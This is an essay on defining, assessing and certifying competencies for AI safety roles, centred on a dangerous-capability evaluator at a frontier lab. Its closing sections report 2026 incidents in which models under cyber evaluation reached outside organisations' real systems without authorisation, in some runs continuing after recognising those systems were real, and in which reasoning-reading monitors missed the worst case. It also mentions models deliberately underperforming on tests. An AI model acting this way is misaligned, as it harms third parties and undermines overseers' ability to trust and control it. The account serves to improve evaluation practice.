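# Defining and certifying the competencies needed for AI safety roles

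## What a competency is, and what AI safety roles lack

AI safety is the work of finding out how AI systems could do serious harm and preventing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses harms as varied as easier access to tools for deception, cyberattacks that threaten national security, and biased outputs that worsen inequality.

AI safety work includes quite different jobs. Researchers study why models behave as they do and look for ways to train them to behave better. Evaluators test what a model can do. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitors that keep users from getting dangerous help, and security staff protect the model from theft and tampering. Governance staff write a company's rules and check that the company follows them. When something goes wrong, incident responders contain the damage and work out what happened.

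Many of these people work at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Others work for government institutes, universities, or nonprofits such as METR, which measures what frontier models can do. Inside the labs, some of the demand comes from safety policies, a lab's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Labs that promise tests in these policies need people who can run them. One edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reported that twelve developers had such a policy.

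The running example is a dangerous-capability evaluator at a frontier lab, who tests whether a model could cause or enable severe harm. Holding her to a standard requires, roughly in this order, finding out what evaluators do, writing down what they must know and be able to do, assessing people against those requirements, deciding whether to certify them, and training staff accordingly.

### Knowledge, skill and attitude

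A competency is a combination of knowledge, skill and attitude that lets a person do a defined piece of work to a stated standard. A competency framework is an organised set of competencies for one or more roles, usually with levels of proficiency. *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles* (2026), a draft reference document on AI jobs from the European standards body CEN, defines competence in almost the same way, as a "demonstrated ability to apply knowledge, skills and attitudes for achieving observable results". Because the ability must be demonstrated, someone who could probably do the work but has never shown it doesn't yet count as competent.

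Driving safely in the rain is an everyday example of a competency. The driver has to know that a wet road lengthens the stopping distance, be able to brake without skidding, and actually slow down, even when she is late and the road is empty. Plenty of drivers have the knowledge and the skill but still crash because they don't slow down.

Suppose an evaluator must report whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and the model fails every attempt. She needs to know that the test may be at fault, because a badly worded prompt, a missing tool or too little time can hide a capability the model has. She needs the skill to rebuild the set-up, run the test again and read through the logs. The attitude she needs is a willingness to ask for two more days just before launch, even when everyone would like to hear that the model can't carry out the attack.

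Attitude is also the easiest part of a competency to leave out of an assessment. CEN's 2025 draft European standard, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, has a table of required knowledge and skills for each competence. CEN considers attitudes integral to every competence, but the draft lists them as recommendations near the end. Ethicists must be able to demonstrate the knowledge and skills, and no matching rule covers attitude. This is understandable, since attitude is hard to examine in an afternoon, but an assessment based on these rules would miss something the evaluator needs.

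### McClelland's case for testing the work itself

Employers have long relied on things that are easier to check than competence, such as a degree, grades or a score on a general aptitude test. McClelland, a Harvard psychologist, attacked this practice in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973). He had first made the argument in a lecture at the Educational Testing Service, which ran some of the tests he was criticizing.

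McClelland argued that aptitude tests predict school grades because both involve the same sort of exercise, but that grades predict little outside school. In one study of research scientists that he cites, the most successful third had a college grade average of 2.73 and the least successful third 2.69. Thorndike and Hagen had computed 12,000 correlations between aptitude scores and later occupational success, and found no more significant ones than chance would produce. Where scores and success do correlate, McClelland suspected that social class explained both. For example, intelligence scores correlated .45 with proficiency at selling stocks and bonds and −.08 with proficiency at canvassing, but he pointed out that those jobs also differ in the accent, manners and family connections they reward.

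His alternative was criterion sampling, which means working out what a job consists of and then testing people on samples of it. A driving test does this for driving. To test who will make a good policeman, an examiner would follow policemen around, list what they do, and draw the test from the list. Applicants to the Boston police at the time instead sat a three-hour intelligence test with words like "pyromaniac" and "lexicon" in it. With criterion sampling, a person's score should rise as she gets better at the job. The examiner can also publish what the test covers, because people who practise for it are also practising the work.

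The evidence is uneven. McClelland also compared eight straight-A students from a class he had taught with eight who barely passed, and could not tell the two lists apart 15 to 18 years later, but sixteen people is a very small sample. A more serious problem is that everyone in the study of scientists had already got through college and into research. If the weakest candidates drop out before anyone starts measuring, ability will look less important than it is. McClelland knew this argument and replied that entry requirements may have nothing to do with success in the job. In Thorndike and Hagen's data, for example, finger dexterity correlated negatively with dentists' income, even though it seems essential to the work. That is a reason to doubt one test, but it doesn't show that general ability is irrelevant.

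The main objection to McClelland is that general ability does predict performance. He reported some of the most awkward figures for his argument himself. Ghiselli, reviewing fifty years of research, had found that intelligence tests correlate .42 with success in job training and .23 with job performance, each figure based on more than 10,000 cases. Squaring these correlations shows that about 18 percent of the variation in training success and 5 percent of the variation in job performance is associated with test scores. McClelland complained that Ghiselli cited no sources and didn't state how he had measured proficiency, and guessed that much of it came down to supervisors' opinions. *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* (Barrett and Depinet, 1991) examined five of McClelland's claims, including the claim that competencies would predict important behaviour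 better than traditional tests do. That claim was open to challenge because McClelland had presented his proposals as brainstorming, without hard evidence that they would work better.

The objection is strong when applied to hiring. A lab that hires an evaluator this year does so partly for her ability to learn next year's methods, and Ghiselli's correlation was higher for training. The objection is much weaker against testing the work itself. A correlation of .23 is far too low to settle whether a particular person can run a sound cyber evaluation, and a lab that needs to know can ask her to run one.

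But the older practice continues in CEN's ethicist draft, which has candidates demonstrate their knowledge through educational or professional qualifications and experience. This is close to what McClelland criticized.

McClelland recognized that criterion sampling could produce too many narrow tests. One project that followed the method found more than fifty separate skills for apprentices in a single woodworking trade, some as narrow as "measures angles". Doing the same across occupations would produce thousands of tests. He therefore wanted to test broader competencies, such as communicating clearly, that are useful in many kinds of work. How broad these competencies should be is also an open question for AI safety.

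### Certificates, certification, licences and accreditation

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what an employer or regulator can conclude from a piece of paper.

| | Who issues it | On what evidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of completion | The course provider | The person finished the course | No proof of having taken the course |
| Certification | An independent body, usually non-governmental | The person met a standard, however she learned | She can usually still work, but cannot claim the credential |
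| Licence | A government, or a body with legal authority | The person met the legal requirements | She may not do the work |
| Accreditation | A body that reviews certifiers, testers or auditors | The organisation or its programme met a standard | It can often still operate, but outsiders have less reason to trust its verdicts |

Some courses end with a test, which makes their certificates easy to confuse with certifications. The US-based Institute for Credentialing Excellence (ICE) calls the credential from such a course an assessment-based certificate. According to ICE's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program*, the test for an assessment-based certificate checks whether people learned what the course taught, while a certification exam is independent of any particular course and usually covers more material. ICE's *Defining Features of Quality Certification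 and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010) describes certification as a voluntary process that ends in a time-limited credential.

Licensing is also confused with certification. The International Certification & Reciprocity Consortium points out that many jurisdictions call their licensing process "certification", particularly where lawmakers have written a private certifier's requirements into the licensing statute. Writing those requirements into law can make a voluntary credential compulsory under the same name.

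Suppose the evaluator finishes her lab's two-week course on cyber testing. She gets a certificate of completion, and it shows that she was there. If an outside body then watches her design and run an evaluation, and judges it against a published standard, she can earn a certification. If a law barred anyone without that certification from signing off on a model's release, she would in effect hold a licence. Accreditation concerns the outside body: somebody has checked that it knows how to judge evaluators. (The Institute for Credentialing Excellence describes accreditation as an independent group's check that a programme meets industry standards.)

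### The frameworks that exist

A certifier needs a standard to certify against. As of October 2026, frontier safety roles don't seem to have a generally accepted competency framework, although frameworks exist for related kinds of work.

The closest match is CWA 18398, the finished version of CEN's draft on AI jobs. It is a workshop agreement, which interested parties draft together under CEN's procedures, and CEN says explicitly that such agreements are not official standards. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* (2026), describes it as a non-exhaustive reference point.

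The February 2026 draft has 37 role profiles, including one for an "AI Safety Specialist". The specialist's tasks include abuse detection, content moderation, risk assessment and help with incident response, and the related titles include "AI Trust and Safety Engineer". One of the eight competences is sustainability management. The tasks do not explicitly include testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network. CEN describes roles in AI safety and evaluation as emerging rather than fully established.

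SFIA, a skills framework for digital work, has seven levels of responsibility. Its *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* has since mapped the published profiles onto those levels. The "AI Quality & Evaluation Specialist" there looks closer to the evaluator's job. This person judges systems for quality, robustness, fairness, safety and assurance, but dangerous capabilities don't appear by name there either.

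Other frameworks sit further away:

- For general AI skills, Italy has a national standard, UNI 11621-8, with twelve AI profiles, and the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework* (2026) covers employees in all kinds of roles.
- Responsible AI, the work on the ethical and social effects of AI products, now has the ethicist standard in final form. EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), the Estonian edition, took effect on 17 August 2026.
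- Cybersecurity has the NICE framework in the United States.
- For AI assurance, the checking of AI systems and of the claims their makers make about them, SFIA offers guidance on roles, and the UK government has set out plans for a consortium on the profession.

A lab could borrow from most of these. For instance, an evaluator who tests for cyber capabilities needs a good deal of ordinary security knowledge, which the lab wouldn't have to define again. But the lab would have to write its own definition of the unusual part of her job, which is drawing a defensible conclusion about what someone could do by misusing a model.

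### Unclear roles and short-lived skills

Writing it is difficult for two reasons. First, poorly defined roles leave nothing stable to test against. Similar AI job titles can describe different roles, as CEN notes, and different titles can describe the same one. Suppose a certifier builds an exam for "AI safety specialists" from CEN's draft profile, and someone who has spent five years on content moderation deservedly passes. If a frontier lab then hires her to find out whether a model can write working malware, her certification will be accurate but nearly worthless for that job.

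Teachers have the same problem as examiners. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) sorted responsible-AI jobs into an ontology of roles and skills. They argued that nobody can train people with meaningful learning objectives without clarity about what such roles are for. Roles also vary with the size of the employer. In a small organisation one person may handle development, deployment and oversight, while a large one may split a single role among several specialists. A careful description of a job at one employer can therefore fit nobody at another.

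The other difficulty is that skills change quickly, so a standard can be out of date before anyone is certified under it. CEN called for participants in the CWA 18398 workshop on 16 April 2025 and announced the finished document on 2 September 2026. That took more than sixteen months, by a route that CEN's own guide describes as rapid. A certifier would still have to write an exam, set a passing score and examine people. Margiovanni, in *Twelve Jobs in Search of a Market*, an essay on the Italian standard, says AI changes every six months and finds it almost paradoxical to standardise its trades. Six months is a blogger's rough figure, but the standard would arrive late even if the true figure were a year.

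The usual answer is to describe capabilities that last. SFIA's stated aim in *a framework for AI skills* is to focus on enduring capabilities that carry over to any AI tool, since static frameworks are hard to maintain when the technology moves this fast. CEN likewise designed the ethicist competences to stay valid as technology and job roles change. This works up to a point. Whatever software she is using, an evaluator will need to tell whether a model can't do something or the test failed to bring it out.

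But the more general the wording, the less guidance it gives examiners. At the fourth of its seven levels, SFIA describes the AI Safety Specialist as conducting safety assessments and designing controls to reduce harm. That description will probably still be accurate in ten years, but two examiners could watch the same candidate today and disagree completely about whether she does the work well enough. Naming the attacks she must be able to test for and the tools she must use would settle much of their disagreement, but someone would have to rewrite the standard when the tools changed.

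## Establishing which roles exist and what the people in them do

Before a lab can write a standard for evaluators, it has to find out what evaluators do, which it can't learn from their job titles. Occupational psychologists call this job analysis, the systematic study of what people in a role do and what doing it well requires. An analyst would normally start from an occupation already listed in a database. When Rismani and Moon searched for responsible-AI jobs, the US government's database, O*NET, listed 923 occupations, and its European counterpart, ESCO, listed 3,008. Neither covered the new jobs well. The closest matches in O*NET included "data scientist" and "database architect".

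So the analyst has to make her own list of roles. A sensible order is to collect job postings, interview the people who hold the jobs and their managers, watch some of the work, and then group her findings by task and responsibility. She can use job titles to find the postings and mostly ignore the titles after that.

### Postings, interviews and observation

Job postings are easy to collect and show what employers were willing to put in writing when hiring, but they are also advertisements and wish lists. Rismani and Moon searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, added postings from specialist mailing lists, and kept 79. Because postings might not match the real jobs, the researchers also interviewed 14 people who had held such a job for at least three months.

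The interviews sometimes contradicted the job postings. When a posting for a manager named a degree, it was usually a technical one. All the managers interviewed had at least a master's degree, but most had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy and had taught themselves AI ethics. Postings also asked for skills from many disciplines, while the people in the jobs had usually specialised in one or two. A framework copied from the postings would have excluded most of the managers already doing the work.

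Rismani and Moon identified seven occupations: technical researchers (24 postings), researchers in law, philosophy and the social sciences (14), data scientists (10), engineers (8), managers (7), directors (4) and policy analysts (4). They interviewed no data scientists or engineers, so their account of those two occupations is based entirely on job postings. The closest match to our evaluator was a single posting for a "safety specialist", who would test systems built on large language models and look for failures. Rismani and Moon put it in a group of emerging jobs too rare to classify. Their ontology is now useful mainly as history and as an example of how to combine evidence from job postings and interviews.

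People who hold a job can describe parts of it that no posting mentions, but they usually know it at only one employer and may have reasons to make it sound attractive. For example, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, published an account by its research managers, who describe their work as guiding, coordinating and supporting the researchers. They openly say that the account is partly an invitation to apply. People who supervise a role can compare several people doing the same job, but they mostly see the finished work. An evaluator's supervisor, for instance, may read the final report and know little about how the evaluator produced it.

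McClelland recommended observation when he wanted examiners to follow policemen around. It depends much less on anyone's memory or motives. An analyst who sat beside an evaluator for a week might see the evaluator spend three days working out why a test environment keeps crashing, which she might never mention in an interview because it doesn't feel like her real work. But observation is slow, covers few people, and will probably miss rare events such as a result that threatens a launch. A lab may also be reluctant to let an outsider watch tests on an unreleased model. The published evidence on AI safety roles consists almost entirely of job postings and interviews.

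### What 3,654 job postings show

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs a widely used job board. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skillsets it needed. An analyst who counted the tags in 2026 found research on 43 percent of the listings, policy on 24 percent, software engineering on 21 percent, and operations and information security on 19 percent each.

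The mix of jobs at the AI companies was quite different. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek had 645 of the postings, of which 49 percent carried the information security tag, against 39 percent for software engineering and 37 percent for research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, points out that very few programmes prepare people for security work. Someone who learned about these companies only by talking to their researchers could easily overlook security, the largest group of jobs they advertised.

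However, the tags don't show what people do. An evaluator who tests whether a model can break into a network and an engineer who stops intruders from stealing the model could both have the "information security" tag. Only 9 percent of 349 leadership postings had the research tag, but the board tags only the most important skills, so a head of evaluations may still need a research background.

The sample also has problems. Many jobs never appear on the board because employers fill them privately or advertise elsewhere, and senior posts are probably the most affected. One large employer can also dominate a category. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had 215 of the 386 public-sector postings, and a third of its postings called for software engineering, compared with 12 percent for other public bodies. Until mid-2024 the board tagged strategy jobs as operations, so the figure for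 operations is too high.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS has twice interviewed people in the field about the staff they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum username) conducted 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). They described three archetypes:

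- A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory to current experiments. Connectors choose what to test on the basis of their own theoretical models, and often need a long time before they produce anything useful.
- An Iterator is a strong experimenter who works in short cycles, running a test, learning from it and quickly setting up the next.
- An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

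These descriptions are loose. According to yams and colleagues, people's abilities converge with experience, so senior researchers often don't fit neatly into any of the three.

Safety teams at frontier labs wanted Iterators most and Amplifiers second. They had a large backlog of experiments to run, and they set a very high bar for software skills, since many developers would struggle with a codebase the size of a lab's. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators most. They had little use for more Connectors, because most of these organisations already existed to pursue one Connector's ideas. Organisations with between 10 and 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most, presumably because they had enough people to need managing.

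In the last quarter of 2025, MATS carried out another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance and policy. The main change was in attitudes to Connectors. Few organisations were interested in hiring them in 2024, but most of the technical organisations now expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work.

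I would be wrong to read this as a measured change in hiring, since it is mostly a change in forecasts.

Interviewees still mostly wanted to hire the same kind of person. The two rounds of interviews also involved different people, the later one covered governance more, and MATS describes its results as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked, but that the archetypes still seemed solid. It added that labs were now looking for something between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste", a very good sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

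Neither round identified information security as the labs' main need, although it was the most common tag on their job postings. These findings may be compatible, because MATS asked mainly about technical safety research, while the job board also listed roles protecting the labs' systems. An analyst who relied on either source alone would misjudge which roles exist at a lab.

### Research and production at frontier labs

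According to the 2025 interviews, technical safety research and production implementation are also separate roles at frontier labs, though job titles tend not to show this. Researchers explore and test new ideas for making models safer. Implementers build those ideas into a working product and must ensure that improving the model in one respect doesn't make it worse in others.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a small model refuse to help with malware. An implementer then has to make the method work in the lab's main product. If the product's model starts refusing ordinary questions from security engineers or writing worse code, she has to find out why and fix it, possibly while other teams are changing the same model for their own reasons.

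MATS reports that nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, probably because the conflicts between goals only appear in the full production system, which outsiders can't see or change. The work also takes senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. Labs therefore fill these roles largely from their own engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders have a better chance of getting a research role, particularly if they have specific expertise such as evaluating language models.

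An outside analyst writing a framework can learn a fair amount about safety research from published papers and from people who have done it at universities or nonprofits. She needs a lab's cooperation to describe implementation work, and without it that part of her framework will be guesswork. The evaluator's job is closer to research, so outsiders can describe much of it, although they won't know the internal tools evaluators use.

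### Do employers know what they need?

Most of this evidence comes from people who hire, who can say whom they want but may not know what their best people do. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. This is useful to a job hunter, but an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about what a Mandarin speaker would do at work. The results appeared in a short newsletter, without the wording of the questions or the number of people who gave each answer.

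*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the work in a little more detail. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers and wrote profiles of an engineer and of research, communications and policy leads. The engineer, for instance, can turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. BlueDot says the profiles are composites and only illustrative. The article ends by recommending BlueDot's own course, so BlueDot has an interest in what employers are found to need, as does MATS, which trains people for these jobs.

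The managers most wanted people who could lead work independently. MATS heard much the same in 2025, and explained that organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire only those who need little supervision. The preference therefore reflects employers' staffing. If a framework required every evaluator to work without supervision, it would base a permanent standard on a temporary shortage and rule out juniors who could do good work under a competent supervisor.

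The agreement between these sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on overlapping groups of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges that, outside its section on grantmaking, it relies heavily on MATS and on Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the 2024 report. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd later described the 2024 interviewees as 31 leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs. The report's own list is broader and includes funders, strategists and social scientists, some of whom may never have hired a safety researcher.

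Coverage of governance and operations is thin. MATS warns that its 2025 observations on governance come from fewer interviews. The review found almost no public information on what governance organisations need. It had to supply its own definitions of operations (contracts, pay, recruitment systems and so on) and fieldbuilding (bringing people into AI safety, training them and matching them with employers). According to the review, the two overlap a lot, and many posts about hiring never define "research".

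A harsher criticism is that organisations can't say what they need. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and people who work in recruitment or talent matching. Five interviewees described jobs that employers had put together from leftover needs, so that one posting covered several distinct functions. Someone in talent matching had received requests to screen candidates for taste, judgment and a unique online presence, none of which had a shared definition. In another case, an employer's work test focused on a different skillset from the job description.

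A reader of the interviewers' previous article had already argued that the field can't define what it needs, and that this leads to badly specified jobs and poor screening. The interviewers replied that they didn't yet have the data to tell whether such problems would pass as the young field matured or would last.

The interviews may be unfair to employers, because most of the 25 interviewees were candidates, and people who have spent months applying for jobs may blame the process. Some of the terms that employers use also have definitions. MATS, for example, explains research taste as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects appropriately and set priorities without constant guidance. A manager may also recognise good judgment reliably without being able to define it.

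But an assessor who has never met that manager can't use a standard the manager hasn't written down. The criticism of job descriptions seems largely right, even if 25 interviews can't show how common the problem is. It is a good reason to study the work directly and to treat an employer's list of requirements as one piece of evidence about it.

### Defining roles by who answers for what

An analyst can also identify roles by asking what each person is responsible for. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code (2025) covers systemic risk, meaning roughly large-scale harm from the capabilities of those models. Companies that sign the Code agree in Measure 8.1 to assign four responsibilities for this risk.

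| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | The Head of Research or Head of Product, with operational managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the company's risk processes, including conducting risk assessments | A Chief Risk Officer |
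| Assurance | Telling the board, or another independent body, whether those processes are adequate | The Head of Internal Audit, with help from outside auditors where appropriate |

The Code's detailed arrangements for larger companies bar the executive in charge of support and monitoring from also running research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk. This matters for evaluators because a Head of Product who is eager to launch next week is the wrong person to decide whether an evaluator gets two more days of testing. The rule applies to the executive, so a lab could still put its evaluators in a research team. But Measure 8.3 lists sufficient independence for staff who assess risk as an example of a healthy risk culture.

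Responsibilities have some advantages over archetypes and titles for defining roles. An archetype describes a person's strengths, which don't determine their job. One evaluator may be an Iterator who runs dozens of experiments and another an Amplifier who coordinates outside testers, but both have the job of finding out what the model can do. Another Iterator could spend her career training models to behave better and never run a dangerous-capability test. Titles are worse because each employer can choose its own. A responsibility shows who is accountable if something goes wrong, and it should stay the same when the tools change.

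A category such as support and monitoring is too coarse to define a role by itself. It includes both an evaluator who tests a model for cyber capabilities and a compliance officer who checks that the tests happened on time, though their jobs need very different skills. The analyst should therefore sort by task first and then by responsibility. A "red-team engineer" at one lab and a "frontier risk researcher" at another hold the same role if they design the same tests and answer for the same results. Two people at one lab may both be called "safety engineer", but they hold different roles if one tests models and the other builds filters for them. Someone who does both jobs should meet the standards for both roles.

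### A first description of the evaluator's role

Published sources are enough for a first draft, which a lab should then correct by interviewing and watching its own evaluators. The Code's glossary can help with the wording. It uses "model elicitation" for technical work to bring out everything a model can do, and it describes rigorous evaluations as reproducible ones that give accurate results in the test setting and provide some evidence of how the model behaves outside it.

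The dangerous-capability evaluator tests whether a model could cause or enable severe harm, and reports her findings to the people who decide on its release. She starts from a specific threat, such as a cyberattack carried out without human help, and designs tests to show whether the model is capable of it. She runs quick tests at agreed points during development and more thorough ones before release. She gives the model the tools, prompts and time it needs to show what it can do, and reads the logs for signs that the test was faulty or that the model deliberately underperformed. She records her methods in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the tests. In her report, she states what the model did, how the test differed from real conditions, and how confident she is in the conclusion. She is accountable for the soundness of the tests and the accuracy of the report, ultimately to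 an executive who does not run research or product development. Other people are accountable for managing the risk, build the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Someone who took no part in her tests tells the board whether the lab's testing is adequate.

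## Writing the competencies for a role

The description of the evaluator's role covers what she does and what she answers for, but it isn't specific enough for an examiner to judge her against. Reading the logs "for signs that the test was faulty", for example, could mean ten minutes' work or two days'. An analyst turns the description into competencies in six steps: listing the tasks, rating their importance and frequency, inferring the knowledge, skills and attitudes behind them, writing statements that an observer could check, setting levels, and having experts review the result. The analyst will go back and forth between the steps, because a statement is often hard to write when its task was badly described.

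### Listing and rating the tasks

A usable task statement has a verb, an object and, where it isn't obvious, a purpose. "Check that the test environment has no connection to outside networks" is a task, unlike "cyber evaluations", which is only a topic. Two people watching an evaluator would agree on whether she was doing the task.

Evaluators and their supervisors then rate each task, perhaps from 1 to 5, for importance (how bad it would be if someone did it badly) and for frequency. It is safer to keep every task above a certain importance, however rare, than to rank tasks by multiplying the two ratings. Suppose preparing charts for the weekly meeting gets 5 for frequency and 2 for importance, while stopping a run that has reached somebody else's computers gets 1 and 5. Multiplying gives the charts 10 and the emergency 5, even though stopping that run may be the most important thing an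 evaluator ever does. Frequency is still useful later, since people will learn the common tasks on the job but have to rehearse the rare ones.

If a lab has only four evaluators, their average ratings mean very little. When three of them rate a task 2 and the fourth rates it 5, the analyst should ask the fourth why, because she may be the only one who has seen the task go wrong.

For each task that remains, the analyst asks what a person who does it badly lacks. An evaluator who overlooks an open network connection may not have known that one could exist, may have known but been unable to test for it, or may have been able to test for it but didn't because the run was already late. More training in networks would help with only some of these problems.

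### Critical incidents and cognitive task analysis

People who are asked what their job requires tend to answer with nouns such as "rigour" and "communication". In the critical incident technique, an analyst instead asks them for specific occasions when someone did the job notably well or badly. The American psychologist John Flanagan described the technique in 1954, after he and his colleagues had used it to study military aircrew during the Second World War. For each occasion, the analyst records the situation, what the person did, the result and why the action mattered. The analyst then sorts the actions into groups, names each group, and keeps collecting incidents until new ones stop producing new groups.

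This method suits a role that few people hold, because five evaluators may remember forty incidents between them, and the people who read their reports can add more. But people remember dramatic events best, so they may never mention a skill that prevents trouble every day.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out how experts think while they work. In one version, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed partly through interviews with fire commanders, the analyst goes through a single difficult incident several times with the expert who handled it. They start with the timeline and identify the decision points, then discuss what the expert noticed at each one, what else she considered, and what a beginner would have done. For example, an evaluator might first say she had a feeling that a model's failure wasn't genuine. On the third pass, she might remember that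 the model had given up after the same number of steps in every run, which made her suspect a limit in the test software. The analyst can record that clue so that other evaluators can learn to look for it.

Each interview takes hours, so the method is best for one or two difficult tasks that a few people do very well. It isn't worth the time for routine tasks, and it can't help with tasks that nobody does well yet, which may include parts of this job.

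### The evaluation incidents of 2026

The most useful incidents for the evaluator's role happened in 2026, when models under test at several labs got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Irregular, an outside company that builds cyber evaluations, supplied the test environment in each case. The model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between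 the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed.

Meta and Google had similar cases with the same supplier, Irregular. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quoted a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta did not know its model had breached an outside service until Irregular told it. According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google's model got into three organisations' systems during a test in May and stopped by itself each time.

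These accounts describe how companies set up the tests and what the models did, but contain almost nothing about what any individual evaluator saw or decided. An analyst can infer likely competencies from them, but would have to interview the people who ran the tests to confirm them. The cases also aren't independent. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that Irregular attributed the disclosed cases to one underlying issue and argued that they were not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause doesn't make them a single incident. He is right about the harm, since several organisations suffered it, but the cases provide little more evidence than one incident would about what evaluators need to be able to do.

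Much of what would have helped had to be done before the run. Anthropic concluded that careful validation of every internet path would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a follow-up a month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the challenge has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target will often look for another way to finish. In two of the three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target before it attacked a real one. Finally, testers should phrase limits as instructions. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open and the statement is false.

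Isolating the model isn't suitable for every test. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which testers had deliberately connected it, during one of the institute's tests. An evaluator running such a test has to rely on setting clear limits and watching what the model does.

The runs in the Anthropic incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching would have had time to step in. In all four runs against one of the organisations, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on anyway. But an evaluator can't just trust what a model writes about its situation. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the systems they met as part of a simulation.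 It withdrew that judgement in September, after concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing in the simulation, and admitted that it should have avoided strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. Some new automated monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, missed the worst of the incidents because they also accepted that reasoning. So the evaluator must be able to compare a model's explanation with its actions and with the responses it received.

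The technique also needs examples of good work. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, although it had found only transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday. Evaluators should stop when they suspect a problem, as Anthropic did. It is less clear whether the organisations should have waited until Monday to hear, and a lab should set a time limit for reporting in advance. In a smaller example, METR published an account in August of two of its own security near-misses, although it believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

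### Failings that no evaluator could fix

Turning every one of these lessons into a competency would be unfair to evaluators. Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they imagine a fully competent person in the same position, with the same time, information and authority, and ask whether she would have prevented the accident.

An evaluator could probably have found the open connection, but only if her lab's contract gave her access to Irregular's environment. She couldn't have read the transcripts of all 141,006 runs, because at ten minutes each they would take one person about thirteen years of full-time work. Even Anthropic's automated search missed some transcripts with internet access, and so missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

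Anthropic blamed several of its own practices. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and for most evaluations it had only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. Managers are responsible for these decisions. Some of them point to competencies for another role, since the person who signs a contract with a supplier should be able to specify who checks the isolation and how. No competency would solve other problems, such as having too few staff.

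It is sometimes harder to tell whether a failing comes from a lack of competence or from working conditions. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. The reviewers may have shown poor judgement, or they may have been rushed, because the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them that spring. Even good reviewers may dismiss valid warnings when they are in a hurry. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help reviewers whatever their level of competence.

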